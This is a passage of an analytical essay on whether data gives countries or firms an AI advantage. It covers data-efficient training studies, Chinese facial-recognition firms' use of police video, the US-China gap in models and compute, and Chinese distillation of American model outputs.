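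Better training methods can improve the best model that a fixed amount of data can produce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. Their baseline, the standard approach of training larger models and repeating the text, eventually got worse because the models began to memorise the text. To improve on it, they used up to 30 times the usual strength of weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by keeping parameters small. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is known as ensembling.

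Together the changes matched the baseline with 5.17 times less data, a figure extrapolated to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, needed 3.75 times less. They then trained an existing language model further on mathematics. An ensemble of eight, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while one model trained in the original way on the full 73 billion scored 39.2. Kim and colleagues count this as 17.5 times less data. The comparison favours the ensemble, because its models also used a better batch size (the number of examples processed at once), while the run on the full dataset kept its original settings. The change in batch size alone had raised the small-data score by about four points.

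The methods do save data, and the savings seem to fit the multiplying model. Kim and colleagues repeated the web-text experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict roughly the same saving at every size. If that holds, a firm with 100 times as much text as a rival keeps its 100:1 lead when both adopt the same recipe.

In a follow-up from October 2026, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues tested how much finite amounts of compute can improve models trained on 100 million tokens. The earlier recipe reached its best loss, 3.35, at about 10^19 arithmetic operations, after which its loss rose with more compute. By adjusting the settings to the size of each run and adding ensembles, they reached 3.27 with the same compute and just under 3.20 with ten times as much. Compute can therefore go on replacing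 data for longer than older recipes implied, but further gains require much more of it.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how quickly the returns to extra training diminish. It trained an ensemble on 100 million tokens, with each new model learning partly from the one before. After 256 passes, the ensemble matched a standard baseline that had about 12 times as much data. After 960 passes, the figure was 12.9 times, so almost four times as much training raised data efficiency by less than a tenth.

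This bears out Hwang's warning about the need for affordable compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applies Tucker and colleagues' two effects to compute. As training gets cheaper, more developers can reproduce last year's results. Training an image classifier to the same standard cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. But the biggest spenders also get more for their money, so they tend to reach each new capability first. Their lead shrinks mainly on tasks with little room left to improve, such as reading handwritten digits.

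Pilz and colleagues also point out that a developer does not have to pay for pretraining when a richer one publishes its model. A firm with little data and compute can start from that large pretrained model and get the benefit that Hernandez and colleagues measured, but it then depends on the richer developer to keep releasing models.

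## What happened to countries and firms after 2021

The best evidence that data can give companies an advantage comes from facial recognition in China. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studied companies that gained access to police data through government contracts. Those that got more data later released more commercial software.

### From police video to shop software

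A company that supplies facial recognition to a Chinese police force can train its algorithms on video from street cameras, and possibly on photos labelled with people's names. Private data is not a close substitute for this government data. Beraja and colleagues quote former premier Li Keqiang as saying that government agencies control 80 per cent of the data in China.

A police contract also brings money, reputation and political connections, so comparing companies with and without contracts wouldn't isolate the effect of data. Beraja and colleagues instead compared companies that all had police contracts. From 7,837 facial-recognition companies and nearly three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019, they found 919 companies whose first government contract came from a public security agency. They classed a contract as data-rich if the area had more high-resolution cameras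 per resident than the median, and as data-scarce if it had fewer. They counted the software products each company registered with the industry ministry before and after the contract.

| Rise in a company's products three years after its first contract | Data-scarce contract | Data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government software | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

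The difference of 1.9 commercial products is 20.2 per cent of what the companies had produced before the contract, and the standard error implies a range of about 0.8 to 2.9 products. But companies with data-scarce contracts also grew a lot, so the additional data explains only about a quarter of the growth that followed a data-rich contract.

Companies that won data-rich contracts were older and better funded, which could have explained the result, but the difference remained when Beraja and colleagues controlled for age, funding and earlier output. The two groups had also been releasing software at similar rates before the contracts. The difference remained, too, when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, or contracts in a company's home province, where political connections would probably matter most. The measurements are weaker, because Beraja and colleagues counted cameras without observing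 how much video each company received, and their count of products doesn't show how well the products worked.

In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang speculates that the cause is "algorithm spillover", where a company uses the same algorithm for the police and for private customers. For example, it might adapt an algorithm trained on street video to track shoppers in a store. This is effectively transfer learning, and it makes the police video more valuable to the company that has it. CSET's argument assumes that small-data methods make a large stock of data less valuable to its owner, but transfer learning, which is one of those methods, seems to do the opposite here.

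Beraja and colleagues also found that data-rich contracts helped the more productive half of companies and the less productive half by similar amounts, so the benefit didn't go mainly to companies that were already strong. However, they warned that a government that gives data to selected companies could discourage others from entering the market.

It is less clear how widely the result applies. Beraja and colleagues tested only facial recognition, though they suggest that health records and satellite data could have the same effect, and mention a contract that may give Amazon access to British medical records. They also compared Chinese companies with one another, so they didn't measure a lead over American companies.

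### The gap between American and Chinese models

Two months after the CSET report, Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, predicted that the United States might keep its lead in AI if new ideas led to another breakthrough like deep learning, because censorship and political control hold back original research in China. If large datasets for improving existing algorithms mattered most, they thought China might well become the overall leader.

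In late 2026 the United States leads in general-purpose models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December the top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on an index designed for comparisons over time. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level another Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier.

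The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights in November, down from 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, two earlier Chinese models. Three releases are too few to establish a reliable trend, and the lag grows every day until the next release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so China leads by about three months among models that anyone can download.

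Other estimates of the gap are larger. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones, whatever their country. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. Raschka counts only public models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which could explain some of the difference.

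A single index can also hide large gaps in particular skills. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 was about three months behind. American and British government testers examined its hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that the model scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Those hacking scores date from July, before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro.

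### Why the American lead doesn't confirm the thesis

If small-data methods had cancelled out a Chinese data advantage, the United States might well be ahead today. But it might also be ahead because it has far more compute.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs, since the amount of heat a building can remove limits how many chips it can run. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them appeared to be operating. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimated a total capacity equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's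 Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times the capacity of the central estimate and about eight times the top of the range.

China has plenty of electricity for such sites but lacks chips, largely because US export controls restrict both the sale of advanced chips and China's ability to make its own. Huawei's 910C chip has about three quarters of the performance of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times the H100's performance. Huawei also makes fewer chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

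The gap between the countries is smaller than the gap between the two companies. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. One reason may be that Chinese developers have also used smuggled Nvidia chips and rented others in data centres abroad. The commentator Parekh describes both practices in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), and adds that the US government and American laboratories moved to cut them off in November 2026.

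Compute also affects where researchers work. Wang argues that American laboratories attract engineers from China with higher pay and access to more compute. So even if part of the American lead comes from talent, the United States may have some of that talent because of its compute.

China may also have different priorities. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers competing on other kinds of progress, because of both industry constraints and government policy. To the extent that this is true, a ranking of general-purpose models measures progress toward a goal that China is only partly pursuing.

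Finally, China's supposed advantage may have been in the wrong kind of data. General-purpose language models learn first from enormous amounts of public text, which companies in both countries can collect. Payment records and street video add little to a model that people use to write code. This explanation has less in common with the small-data thesis than with CSET's 2020 paper on military data, which argued that data for one purpose may be useless for another.

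The prediction by Karpa and colleagues has the same problem. They expected large datasets to favour China because they were thinking of surveillance data. Large datasets turned out to matter a great deal, but language models needed kinds that surveillance doesn't supply.

None of this rules out the thesis. China is surprisingly close to the United States for a country with perhaps a seventh to a ninth of the compute. More efficient methods could be part of the reason, and so could data that Chinese developers get from American models.

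### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The developer asks the teacher many questions and keeps the best answers as training examples. This combines two of CSET's five categories, because the answers are synthetic data and the student is usually a pretrained model that needs only further training.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents on the practice. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They used another OpenAI model to translate the answers, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers later used OpenAI models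 to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

These datasets are tiny compared with the trillions of words used in pretraining, and distillation also saves compute. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and reuse it. But distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the student model still needs substantial compute.

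Distillation is some of the best real-world evidence that data-saving methods narrow gaps. The leader gains little from answers its own model can already produce, while a follower gets examples that would otherwise be slow and expensive to collect. This resembles Tucker and colleagues' adding model, in which a lead narrows. CSET's researchers hoped to show that Washington had less to fear from China's data, but in this case the data-poor side is Chinese, and China's AI companies are the clearest beneficiaries.

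Distillation also makes the follower dependent, because a developer can't copy answers from a model that is unreleased or that it can't access. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs elsewhere. According to Parekh, the same November push that targeted chips also included restricting the use of American models' outputs. If such restrictions work, they should show how much Chinese developers had depended on those outputs.

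In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. American officials had raised the subject with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against actual theft, but they made no firm commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems.

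It is disputed how much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, each side has an interest in its answer, and neither offered a measurement. The documents Reuters reviewed show that the practice is common, but a convincing estimate of its effect would require comparing something like two versions of the same Chinese model, one trained with American outputs and one without.

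Distillation also complicates CSET's earlier view that China's armed forces would gain little from commercial data. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes another Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Commercial data such as delivery records may be useless to an army, but a general-purpose model can produce examples for many tasks, including military ones. The researchers' use of these outputs doesn't show that the resulting systems work well.

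### Better data or better learning

The small-data thesis implies that data should matter less as methods improve. The podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel thinks this mostly hasn't happened. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he argues that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that it isn't clear they have become much better at learning from each example.

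Much of this data is expensive and specific. Developers pay lawyers to write realistic securities filings, consultants to write market research and office workers to polish Word files. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who also write the criteria for grading answers. Reinforcement learning then uses compute to produce more data. The model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, a checker identifies the successful attempts, and the model trains on those. CSET counted reinforcement learning as a small-data approach, while Patel describes it as a way to make huge quantities of data, and both descriptions are accurate.

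Patel's main evidence that data drives progress is how quickly followers catch up. He reasons that anyone with access to a model can copy its answers, but not the training tricks and design details behind it. If those tricks drove progress, followers would find it harder to stay within a few months of the leaders.

Fast copying suggests that data drives progress, but it doesn't separate data from methods as well as Patel thinks. If a laboratory finds a better algorithm and its model gives better answers, a rival that trains on those answers benefits from the algorithm without seeing it. Researchers also publish many methods and can rediscover others. We would therefore expect fast copying even if better methods drove progress.

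His comparison with people is stronger evidence that models still learn inefficiently. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, which is at least 50,000 times as much. He also argues that larger models can't close the gap. In the standard "Chinchilla" scaling law, a model's loss is a sum:

loss = E + A ÷ (model size)^α + B ÷ (training data)^β

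As in Barnett's equation, no training can remove E. With an efficient split between model size and data, the other two terms are of similar size. An infinitely large model would remove only the model-size term, so the data term could nearly double without raising the total. The data term changes slowly with the amount of data, and with the published constants, such a model would still need about a ninth of the data.

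Laboratories such as Flapping Airplanes see this inefficiency as an opportunity and are looking for new training methods that need far less data. Their best argument is the human brain, which can learn language from a few hundred million words. But the brain's example doesn't show that anyone knows how to build such a system, and founding a company shows only that its backers believe it can be done.

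Experiments with limited data give a better idea of current progress. Kim and colleagues extrapolated the roughly fivefold saving for 200 million tokens, about the amount in Patel's estimate for a person. That saving is useful, but even a model trained on a billion tokens falls far short of an adult's command of language. Such results count against a strong version of Patel's view, in which methods contribute almost nothing. They don't show that leading models have improved this way, since those models train on vastly more text.

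The large laboratories also have a reason to tolerate inefficiency. Patel points out that a company can spend heavily to train a model on a common task and spread the cost over billions of uses. Hwang expected this in 2020.

Even if Patel is right, his argument doesn't revive the old case for a Chinese advantage. The data he describes comes from paid experts and from compute, not from a large population with mobile phones, and the United States has the advantage in money and chips. Robotics may be the exception. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while robots still can't handle complex, open-ended tasks after training on millions of hours of demonstrations. As long as that is true, a country that can record much more physical work than its rivals could have a data advantage, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission now thinks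 this is where China's strength lies.
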